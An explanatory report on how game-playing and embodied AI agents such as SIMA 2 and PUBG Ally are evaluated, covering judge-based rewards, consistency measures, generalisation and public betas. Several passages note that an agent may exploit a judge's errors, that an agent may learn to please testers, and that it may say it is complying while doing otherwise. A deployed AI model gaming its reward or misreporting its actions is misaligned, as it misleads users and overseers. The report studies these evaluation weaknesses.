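Gemini judges SIMA 2 directly from video, scoring each attempt from 0 to 100 on written criteria that include completing the task and avoiding unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as a success. The SIMA Team adjusted Gemini's instructions until the scores agreed with people's choices between pairs of videos in a small set.

Such choices show which attempt people prefer, but not whether either one succeeded. If Gemini scores two failed attempts 70 and 55, it may have ranked them correctly, but both would count as successes with a threshold of 50. Matching people's preferences therefore doesn't by itself show that the threshold is right.

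The team used these scores to train SIMA 2 in ASKA, the Viking game excluded from its earlier training. The agent attempted a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. Gemini scored the attempts, the agent trained on them, and the cycle repeated. At first, the agent scored above 50 on less than a quarter of the tasks. By the end, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average was higher than that of people with at least several hours of experience in ASKA.

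This method needs no new human demonstrations and no access to the engine state, so it could work in games where researchers can't write a check for every task. But Gemini's scores served as both the reward and the measure of progress, so a rising score could mean that the agent had learned the task, learned behavior that Gemini scores highly, or both. The comparison with people has the same weakness, because someone who looks around before picking the berries has completed the task but may lose points for unnecessary actions.

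False successes do the most damage when the agent is still weak. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026), which studies robots that learn from their own attempts without conversation, reports a judge that recognised every real success but also passed 11% of failures. If an agent succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts, this judge would pass those 10 and about 10 of the 90 failures, so about half of the approved examples would teach the agent something wrong. If the agent succeeds in 80 attempts, only about 2 of the 82 approved examples would be failures. Training can also raise the judge's error rate, because an agent rewarded for a failure that looks like a success will probably repeat it.

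One safeguard is a second check that is not used in training. *Keep or Roll Back?* used such a check to test a small vision-language model that decided whether to keep each new version of a robot's control system. The model kept 3 of 15 versions, and the outside check rejected none of those three. However, the model also discarded two real improvements, which slowed learning. The result is encouraging, but the model only chose between finished versions. An agent that trains directly on a judge's scores has many more chances to exploit the judge's errors.

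The SIMA Team also tested an agent without relying on Gemini's scores. This agent had practised in ASKA on tasks that one Gemini model generated and another scored. People then gave it instructions to see how far it could advance through the game's technology tree, the sequence of things a player can build. Within an hour it had built a shelter, getting much further through the tree than SIMA 2 had before this practice. *SIMA 2* gives no success rate for repeated attempts, but building a shelter is stronger evidence of a new skill than a higher score from the model used to train the agent.

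## Does the agent succeed every time, and in worlds it has not seen?

SIMA 2 built a shelter in ASKA, which shows that it can, but not how often it would succeed again or whether it would do as well in another game. An average success rate doesn't show these things either, because it combines repeated attempts in the same situation with attempts in different ones.

### What an 80% success rate can hide

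Agents A and B from the earlier example both fetch the cup in 80% of episodes. Agent A has the same 80% chance in every kitchen, while agent B always succeeds in four-fifths of kitchens and always fails in the rest. The table shows what happens if a person picks a kitchen at random and makes the same request ten times, assuming that agent A's attempts are independent.

| Result | Agent A | Agent B |
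|---|---|---|
| Success on the first attempt | 80% | 80% |
| Success on all ten attempts | 11% (0.8¹⁰) | 80% |
| At least one success in ten attempts | Almost 100% | 80% |

Agent A therefore scores higher on a test that allows retries, and agent B scores higher on one that requires success every time. The first test measures pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and the second measures pass^k, the chance that all k succeed.

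Agents that operate ordinary computer programs show both patterns. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted the same 50 tasks five times each. It succeeded in 87.2% of attempts and completed 88.0% of the tasks at least once. These figures imply that it failed only two of its 220 attempts at the 44 tasks it ever completed, so it completed 42 or 43 tasks every time. An agent with an 87.2% chance of success on every task would complete only about 25 of them all five times. GPT-6 Astra was therefore very similar to agent B.

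Anthropic's Sonnet was much less consistent on a different set of 87 tasks in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026). It passed 24 of the tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 every time. A benchmark that ran each task once could have counted any of the other 12 as a success or a failure.

### Five steps in a row

If an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of an errand's five steps, and the steps are independent, it completes the whole errand 59% of the time (0.9⁵). To complete it 90% of the time, the agent would need about a 98% chance of succeeding at each step.

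Suppose an errand has five steps and the agent succeeds at each one 90% of the time. The steps may not be independent. If the agent fails all five in the same episodes, for example because the room is too dark, it completes the errand 90% of the time. If no two steps fail in the same episode, it completes the errand only 50% of the time. The success rate of the whole errand therefore has to be measured directly, because it can't be calculated from the success rates of the steps alone.

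If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the errand ten times in a row is only about 0.5%, because all 50 steps have to succeed.

### How precise is a score of 70%?

Every success rate also has a margin of error. The usual measure is the standard error, roughly the amount by which chance typically moves a score away from the agent's true rate. For independent episodes, it is:

√(success rate × failure rate / number of episodes)

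DeepMind's Standardised Test Suite (STS) has 1,600 episodes, made up of ten repeats of each of 160 situations. If all 1,600 were independent, a 70% success rate would have a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 72%. But if the ten repeats of a situation always have the same result, they provide no more information than one. The standard error is then about 3.6 points, and the interval is about 63% to 77%.

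The true figure normally lies between these extremes and depends on the correlation between repeats, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always agree. Sonnet's was 0.78 in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*. With that correlation, the standard error in the STS example would be about 3.2 points, and 1,600 episodes would give about as much precision as 200 independent ones. The agents in the STS may well have a lower correlation, because they choose their actions partly at random.

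The larger standard error is the one that matters for predicting how an agent would do in other situations. If the repeats always agree, running the same 160 situations again would produce the same score, but a new set of 160 could easily produce a score 4 points higher or lower. More repeats wouldn't reduce the larger standard error, but doubling the number of situations would reduce it from 3.6 to 2.6 points.

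DeepMind's *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* calculates its error bars across all continuations. If it treats repeats of the same instruction as independent, the error bars are probably too narrow for conclusions about new instructions.

A comparison between two agents can be more precise than either agent's score, because both face the same situations. If a new version solves everything the old one did plus eight more of the 160 situations, its 5-point lead is good evidence of an improvement, even though each score has a standard error of 3.6 points.

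### Repeating the same moment in the Playhouse

The STS measures consistency well because it can return an agent to the same moment ten times. The DeepMind team reports that better agents succeeded more consistently, and illustrates this with five agents' success rates on one lifting scenario.

This is fairly weak evidence about consistency. An agent with a higher average will usually pass more repeats of a given scenario, so the result doesn't show whether a better agent is more like agent A or agent B. Ten repeats also give only a rough estimate of an agent's success rate in one scenario. An agent that succeeds in eight of them could have a true success rate from about 44% to 97%.

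The team also suggests using the repeats to measure how hard a scenario is and how often a poor agent succeeds by guessing.

The simulator can also cause inconsistency between runs. The Playhouse's physics simulator is not entirely deterministic, although the team attributes most of the variation to the agent's choice of actions. *GPUSimBench* (2026) repeated a collision in different simulators with fixed random seeds and no deliberate variation. The outcome should have been the same every time, but in some simulators it varied. An agent could therefore look inconsistent even if it behaves the same way each time, for example because a cup falls off the table in one run but not in another.

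*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) examines two other causes of unreliability: ambiguous instructions and agents that choose a different plan each time. An agent told to "tidy the table" may put the cup in the sink on one run and in the cupboard on the next. If the success check accepts only the sink, the agent will seem unreliable, although a clearer instruction could solve the problem.

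An agent can also have the same success rate every time it is tested and still fail often. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) tested a model called π0.5 on robot-arm tasks with five random seeds. With every seed, the model succeeded 100% of the time at taking meat off a grill, 28% of the time at putting groceries in a cupboard, and 0% of the time at fitting an object onto a square peg. The groceries result is perfectly reproducible, but the model failed at that task about three times out of four.

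### Sixteen correct answers in a row

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The 18 models received a written question, often with an image, and gave one written answer, without a body to control.

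The questions form 136 families of four similar versions, and each model answered every question six times. The strictest score is the chance, calculated from those six attempts, that a model answers all four versions correctly on four attempts each, for 16 correct answers in total. If a model gets just one of its 24 answers in a family wrong, only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four attempts at that version contain no mistake, so the family's score falls from 1 to 0.33.

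The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% on the strict score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest strict score, 92.4%. The gaps between models were wider on the strict score. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts but 29.4 points behind on the strict score.

If mistakes were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would give 16 correct answers in a row only 61% of the time. The best models did better than that because they often failed the same questions every time. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never answered correctly, and half from questions that it answered correctly only sometimes. Trying again may fix the occasional mistakes, but not the consistent ones, such as miscounting the same mugs every time.

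In most of the families where a top model failed, it failed on only one of the four versions. It might, for example, count the mugs correctly in three pictures and miscount them in the fourth. An agent that has succeeded in one kitchen may likewise fail in another that looks almost the same to a person.

An AI judge attributed about 73% of the wrong answers to visual errors, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning setting from low to high increased its strict score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. An agent in a 3D world that stops to think may therefore lose time without seeing its surroundings much more accurately.

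The 85.8% doesn't predict how often an embodied agent would succeed. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had failed, so the models would probably do better on everyday requests. An embodied agent can also walk around the table and count the mugs again, which a model with a single picture can't do. But the agent has to act on its count while the scene may be changing.

The study did not measure how consistent people are. Four people answered one version from each family once, without tools, and were right 90.8% of the time. On a larger set of candidate questions, people did best on visual tasks and worst on mathematical ones, while the models did the reverse. What a person finds easy is a poor guide to what a model will get right, so someone who has seen an agent plan a complicated recipe may not expect it to miscount the eggs.

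### SIMA 2 in familiar games

The main results for SIMA 2 are averages. SiliconANGLE (2025), a technology news site, reports that SIMA 2 completed 65% of the tasks in its training games, compared with 31% for SIMA 1 and 71% for people. The human players already had experience with each game from helping to collect the training data.

SIMA 2 came closest to human performance at interacting with machines and characters and at finding and moving objects. It was weaker at gathering resources and at combat. People did much better at combat without the time limit, so part of the difficulty is acting fast enough.

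An average of 65% can therefore be misleading about a particular request. A player who wants a chair moved can expect better results than one who needs help in a fight. *SIMA 2* doesn't report how often the agent succeeds when it is restarted repeatedly from the same saved game, so its failures could follow either agent A's pattern or agent B's.

Gemini models without game training scored 3.2% and 7.0% in SIMA 2's training environments, so these scores do not show how the models would compare with SIMA 2 in an unfamiliar game.

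### SIMA 2 in ASKA and Minecraft

The SIMA Team measured success in two held-out environments, ASKA and Minecraft. SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than 10 percentage points in both. In ASKA, SIMA 1 could do little more than open the map or pick up an object right next to it. When asked to find a campfire, SIMA 2 looked around, noticed a possible campfire in the distance, walked to it and reported that it had found one. It could also read the labels in unfamiliar menus and choose the right buttons.

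In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed 26 of 50 types of task, including mining coal and fighting zombies. SIMA 1 completed only two, collecting dirt and fighting a spider. But SIMA 2 does not necessarily complete those 26 types reliably, because the test included 15 versions of each. If one success is enough for a type to count as completed, an agent with only a 5% chance of success on each attempt would complete about 27 of the 50.

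SIMA 2's average was above 5%, since it was more than 10 points higher than SIMA 1's. If it had a 10% chance on every attempt, it would have completed about 40 task types on average. It completed only 26, so its successes were probably concentrated in tasks that suited it, which is closer to agent B's pattern.

SIMA 2 had not trained on gameplay from Minecraft or ASKA, but the internet is full of text and images about Minecraft, and Gemini had learned from data of this kind. The team chose Minecraft partly to see how well the agent could use that knowledge. Gemini had probably seen much less about ASKA, which became available only in June 2024. ASKA still resembles the training games in many ways, because players gather wood, craft tools and fight.

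The team also tried SIMA 2 in two less familiar settings. One was The Gunk, a story-driven game in which the player cleans up slime with a suction device. With a person giving instructions, SIMA 2 completed the first 15 to 20 minutes. It worked out from the on-screen words "absorb" and "hold" that it had to hold down the mouse button.

The other setting consisted of realistic-looking 3D worlds that Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model, generates as the agent moves through them. SIMA 2 could find its way to objects there, although all its gameplay training came from video games and research environments. These demonstrations show that it can transfer some skills, but they include no success rates.

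In a further experiment, SIMA 2 practised in Genie 3's city scenes and then attempted tasks in natural ones, such as walking to a red mushroom. It scored higher on most of these tasks than it had before practising, but the scores again came from the Gemini-based judge that had guided its practice.

### How people did on their first try

The human players in the training games were experienced, so it would be unfair to compare their scores with SIMA 2's in a game it had not seen. For ASKA and Minecraft, the team recruited people who played video games but had never played these two. These players received written instructions on the controls and basic rules, but no advice on the tasks.

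Even this comparison is difficult because people learn quickly. After two or three tasks, a player knows the controls and surroundings and is no longer a beginner, so the team counted only first attempts. First-time players succeeded about 32% of the time on 25 ASKA tasks and 19% on 16 Minecraft tasks.

These low scores show that the tasks were hard for beginners, but the scores are imprecise. With so few tasks, the standard error could be as large as 9 or 10 points if the players mostly succeeded and failed on the same ones. The scores also cover only some of the tasks that SIMA 2 attempted, so they aren't directly comparable with its overall average.

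The team concludes that SIMA 2's initial performance is approaching that of a first-time player, but warns against reading too much into the comparison. People more often ran out of time, while agents more often failed because they explored poorly. For example, when time runs out in a search for a campfire, a person might be on the right path while an agent is still searching the same clearing. A longer time limit would probably help the person more, so the size of the gap depends on the limit the researchers chose.

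An agent's first attempt is also weak evidence of how it will do on its tenth. A person who fails to find the crafting menu will probably find it next time, but the original SIMA 2 could make the same mistake the next day, because it keeps only a short history and doesn't learn permanently while it plays. The version that practised in ASKA improved, but only through further training.

### Newer results in unfamiliar worlds

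More recent general models control games much better than the Gemini models that the SIMA Team tested. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) includes five 3D games built with Unreal Engine 5. The researchers did not train their own agent on these games. The table compares two general models with Open-P2P, an agent trained on more than 8,300 hours of human play.

| Game | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Open-P2P |
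|---|---|---|---|
| ObstacleRun3D | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| LastStand | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| MonsterShoot | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| SceneEscape | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| CueChase | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.04 |

Thousands of hours of practice in other games evidently did not prepare Open-P2P for these. The general models' scores, together with GPT-6.2 Sol's results in Grand Theft Auto V, suggest that the 3.2% and 7.0% no longer reflect what general models can do in a 3D game. The general models' scores don't prove that training on gameplay is now unnecessary, because the games, controls and scoring all differ from those in the SIMA 2 tests.

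The averages again hide large differences. GPT-5.5 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 overall but clearly lower in CueChase, where the player has to turn the camera, approach an object and interact with it. Both scored below 0.2 in ObstacleRun3D, which requires well-timed jumps while running. Neither model is among the newest, so newer ones may do better.

Studies of robot control without conversation also show that scores in familiar conditions can poorly predict scores in unfamiliar ones. In *Embodied Interpretability*, π0.5 succeeded in only about 24% of attempts at tasks outside its training. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) tested 12 models inside and outside their training conditions and found that larger models did not consistently do better on its tasks.

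The agent that succeeds most often in familiar conditions may not cope best with change. *Colosseum V2* (2026) compared π0.5 with ACT, a smaller model. When nothing had changed, ACT had a higher success rate than π0.5, with 29.2% against 21.2% on one-arm tasks and 44.5% against 12.6% on two-arm tasks. But π0.5 generalised better when the researchers altered the scene or the required movements. The two models had different training set-ups, so the comparison can't show exactly why.

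## What happens when the public uses these agents?

Once a company releases an agent, it no longer chooses who uses the agent, what they ask for or which microphones they use. Some players shout orders during a firefight, others just chat, and a few try to make the agent say something embarrassing. KRAFTON prepared for this by testing PUBG Ally with recruited players before opening it to the public for two weeks.

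### Forty thousand matches in internet cafés

KRAFTON rented entire internet cafés and recruited more than 1,000 PUBG players, who played about 40,000 matches with development versions of Ally, according to Inven Global's *'AI PUBG Teammate' Raised Through Tens of Thousands of Matches*. Luo and colleagues report nearly 39,000 sessions, probably from the same collection. Players averaged up to 40 matches each, enough to learn the agent's habits and grow tired of them.

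Unlike recordings of human squads, these recordings showed how people talk to and cooperate with an AI teammate. But they can go out of date. If an early version doesn't respond to "cover me", players may stop saying it, and the recordings will contain few examples of the request that the next version most needs to be trained on. KRAFTON kept installing improved versions of Ally while collecting the recordings, so the newest data came from people playing with the newest version.

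KRAFTON chose between candidate models in stages. It first ran automated checks of whether a model used its tools properly and whether its speech matched its actions. It then ran live playtests and A/B tests, in which different players get different versions, and collected survey answers and written comments. The models that did best went into larger playtests.

The developers also tried to predict which version players would prefer by calculating a weighted sum of dialogue and action measurements, but the testers ranked the versions very differently. KRAFTON then released several versions with each update and adjusted the weights to fit the testers' preferences.

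For example, suppose version A scores 90 for action and 50 for dialogue, while version B scores 70 and 75. If action counts for 60% of the total, A wins by 74 to 72. But if players care equally about both, the weights should be equal, and B wins by 72.5 to 70.

This method works only if the developers measure what matters to players. If players prefer B because it remembers their names, but no measurement covers memory, new weights may match the testers' ranking by accident and then fail on the next version. A fair test would check whether the weights predict players' rankings of versions that weren't used to set them. Inven Global's article doesn't report whether the adjusted metric passed such a test.

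### The public beta

The beta ran from 17 June to 1 July 2026 in a mode called Ally Duo. Each player teamed up with Ella, a character built on Ally, and spoke to her in English, Korean or Chinese. According to tbreak's *PUBG’s New AI Teammate Is Live*, players needed a compatible GeForce RTX graphics card with at least 8 gigabytes of memory.

Luo and colleagues report that KRAFTON's beta survey covered 141 countries. Among respondents the company had confirmed as players, positive answers about recommending Ally exceeded negative ones by 25.1 percentage points.

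The balance of 25.1 points is the percentage of positive answers minus the percentage of negative ones. It could come from 62.6% positive and 37.5% negative answers, or from 40% positive, 14.9% negative and the rest neutral, so the balance alone doesn't show whether Ally divided players or few of them disliked it.

Checking that respondents had played excludes people who were judging Ally from a trailer, but it doesn't make the respondents typical. Everyone in the beta had a suitable graphics card and had chosen to talk to an AI. Survey respondents had also chosen to answer, which can shift the result a great deal. Suppose 30% of players liked Ally, 30% disliked it and 40% had no strong opinion, so the true balance is zero. If 10% of those who liked it answered and only 5% of everyone else did, the balance among respondents would be about 23 points in Ally's favor. Annoyed players might just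 as easily have been more likely to answer, in which case the survey would understate Ally's popularity.

A worldwide figure can also hide differences between languages. KRAFTON trained the Korean version with A.X K1, a 519-billion-parameter model from a team led by SK Telecom, and had language experts review all three versions. The quality of the teammates may still have varied by language. Players in 141 countries also speak with many accents, and a misheard order harms them no matter how good the language model is.

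A novelty effect is hard to rule out in two weeks. A teammate that answers players is entertaining in the first match, even if it brings the wrong rifle. KRAFTON could learn more by checking how many players still choose Ally after a month, when they are used to it. The café testers probably had more time to get used to Ally, but they had agreed to play with it, while players at home can leave at any time.

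### Liking a teammate and being helped by it

A player can enjoy Ally's company even if Ally makes them lose more often. The recommendation question doesn't separate enjoyment from Ally's effect on winning. The beta's match results would not have shown that effect either, because, according to TechRadar, players and their AI teammates faced other pairs of the same kind. If 50 such pairs enter a match, their average finishing place is 25.5 however well Ally plays, because every pair includes an Ally.

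To find out whether Ally helps, KRAFTON would need to randomly assign players either Ally or an ordinary bot and match them against the same kind of opponents. It could then compare how long the players in each group survived, how often they got the item they asked for, and whether they wanted to play again, though some of these measures might favour Ally and others the ordinary bot.

An AI teammate that shoots every opponent before the player can aim may improve the pair's results but spoil the game. Kwak (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, quotes KRAFTON's head of game AI research as saying that players dislike AI bots that play too well. The company is therefore developing Ally at a range of skill levels, from one that only fills an empty place to one that plays as well as a person.

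Players' opinions of Ally also depend on the teammates they are used to. GamesBeat noted that human strangers in battle royale games often wander off and leave their partners exposed. A player used to such strangers may recommend an AI that merely stays nearby, even though the same AI may disappoint someone with a regular squad. These opinions are therefore weak evidence of how often Ally understands an order.

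TechRadar's writer was unimpressed by the beta at launch, but KRAFTON's chief executive told investors on 29 July that players had reacted well to Ally's fun and quality (Moon, 2026). He added that the company was developing an upgraded version and considering whether it could charge for the service. Despite the survey's weaknesses, its balance of responses is better evidence than his summary, because a company has an interest in giving investors good news.

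### Darth Vader swears

Some failures appear only when people look for them. Epic Games added a conversational Darth Vader to its shooter Fortnite in May 2025. Players could recruit him to their squad and talk to him through a microphone. Epic said that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash produced his replies and a speech model from ElevenLabs voiced them. The voice imitated the late actor James Earl Jones, with his family's agreement.

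Within hours, players were sharing clips of Vader swearing. In one, he repeated a streamer's swear word while scolding her for using it. Epic told news outlets that it had released a fix within 30 minutes of the incident.

The clip shows why instructing an agent to disapprove of bad language may not be enough. The agent can repeat a word while disapproving of it, and the speech model then reads the whole reply aloud. A filter between the language model and the speech model can catch listed words, but it is much less useful against an insult made of ordinary words or a harmless sentence that becomes offensive as an answer to a particular question.

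A rare failure of this kind may not appear even in tens of thousands of test matches. Suppose an agent gives 20 replies per match and one in a million is unacceptable. In 40,000 matches it would give 800,000 replies, so the developers would have only about a 55% chance of hearing even one unacceptable reply. In 2 million public matches they could expect about 40. The real number would probably be higher, because some players try hard to provoke the agent and need only one success to make a clip.

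These incidents would barely change an average score. Forty bad replies among 40 million lower a success rate by 0.0001 percentage points, but the harm depends on what the character said and who heard it.

KRAFTON told players that Ally does not learn or evolve by itself in real time, and required them to accept a separate notice before playing. With a fixed model, one player's abuse can't retrain the Ally that everyone else meets, but that player could still provoke a bad reply in their own match.

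### Ubisoft's smaller test

Ubisoft was more cautious with Teammates, a first-person shooter prototype it announced in November 2025. The player gives spoken orders to two AI squadmates, Pablo and Sofia. A voice assistant called Jaspar can point out enemies or objects, explain the story and change the game's settings.

Teammates raises some of the same problems as PUBG Ally. An order such as "get behind that wall" requires a squadmate to identify the right wall, reach it and give a reply that matches what it is doing. But Ubisoft can design the levels around what Pablo and Sofia understand, whereas Ally has to work in matches against unpredictable opponents.

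Luo and colleagues note that a few hundred players tried Teammates in a closed playtest, without a controlled study. Such a test can reveal that players don't know what to say, or that a squadmate often goes to the wrong wall. It can't show whether spoken orders are better than a menu of commands, because nobody compared the two under the same conditions. A few hundred invited players are also unlikely to find the rare failures that Fortnite's audience found in an afternoon.

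### What players notice and what tests score

The comments from Ally's playtests concern the whole experience of having a teammate, while most laboratory tests isolate one part of it.

| What matters to players | Evidence from games | What laboratory tests score |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Players valued Ally's quick replies; cloud models often felt too slow | The STS can wait for a slow agent; SCOPER counts calls instead of seconds; AFK-Bench keeps the game running |
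| Following requests | F.A.C.U.L.'s users particularly liked how accurately it carried out commands | Most tests measure this directly, usually with written requests |
| Speech that matches action | KRAFTON found this the hardest technical problem | *Done, But Not Sure* scores reports at the end of a task, not promises made along the way |
| Memory of earlier matches | Players mentioned that Ally recalled names, weapons and landing places | The STS and SIMA 2's tests start each run from a fixed moment |
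| The right level of skill | KRAFTON says players dislike bots that play too well | A higher success rate always counts as better |

Test results match players' judgments most closely on whether the agent carried out a request, but a test usually records only the outcome. If a player asks for cover and Ella does nothing, the player may stay behind a wall. If she answers "covering you" and keeps collecting ammunition, the player may run into the open and die. A check of Ella's position would score both episodes as equal failures, although the second did more damage.

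Players value an agent's memory, which most tests ignore. In an interview published by NVIDIA, KRAFTON's developers describe a player who told Ally their name once and heard it again in the next match. Several other players said that Ally brought up their favourite weapons and landing places unprompted. The developers say such moments led players to treat Ally as a lasting teammate.

These comments show what pleased people, but not how often memory worked. A player is likely to mention that Ally remembered a name and may not notice when it forgot something less personal. Memory can also make errors last longer. If speech recognition mishears a player's name and Ally stores the wrong one, Ally may greet the player by that name in every later match. A useful test would be to tell an agent ten facts, change two of them, and check in a later match which ones it recalls and whether it brings them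 up at a sensible moment.

KRAFTON's developers say that players consistently valued Ally's responsiveness, which fits the experiments in which people preferred faster conversational agents. But players can't easily tell whether a reply was slow because the speech recogniser waited too long for the end of a sentence, because the language model called too many tools, or for some other reason. Developers need timings from each stage to find the cause of the delays that players report.

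According to the interview, feedback also helped the team understand where Ally failed, but the interview includes only examples of praise. It is therefore stronger evidence of which features players enjoy than of how reliable those features are.

### The case for testing early with many players

KRAFTON advises other studios to build a prototype quickly, give it to many real players, use their feedback to improve the model, and repeat. Its developers argue that measurements and a small internal team can't establish what makes a good teammate. They recommend starting this cycle early and keeping each round cheap enough to run often.

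The failed prediction metric supports this argument. If KRAFTON had relied on its original weights, it could have spent months improving a version of Ally that testers liked less. People who build an agent also know which phrases it understands and unconsciously avoid the others. New users start using those other phrases on the first day, such as a nickname for a rifle.

Frequent feedback also carries the risk that the team will train the agent to please its testers. If players reward confident answers, the agent's use of "got it" may grow faster than its ability to fetch things. KRAFTON's automated check, which compares what the agent says with what it does, guards against this, provided that even popular models have to pass it.

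The order of the tests also matters. Sessions with recruited players in rented cafés can expose common misunderstandings while staff are nearby to stop a session. A public beta adds unfamiliar hardware, accents and people who want to break the agent, but the public sees any failures immediately. Developers can reduce the damage by testing how the agent responds to offensive provocations before release and by preparing a way to mute its voice without removing the character from the game.

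Each major change to the agent also requires repeating some of this testing. KRAFTON's head of game AI research named multimodal development as the next step for its AI characters. If that means giving Ally images from the game, it could start to mistake one object for another by sight. Ally could not make this mistake in the 40,000 café matches because it read the engine state as text.
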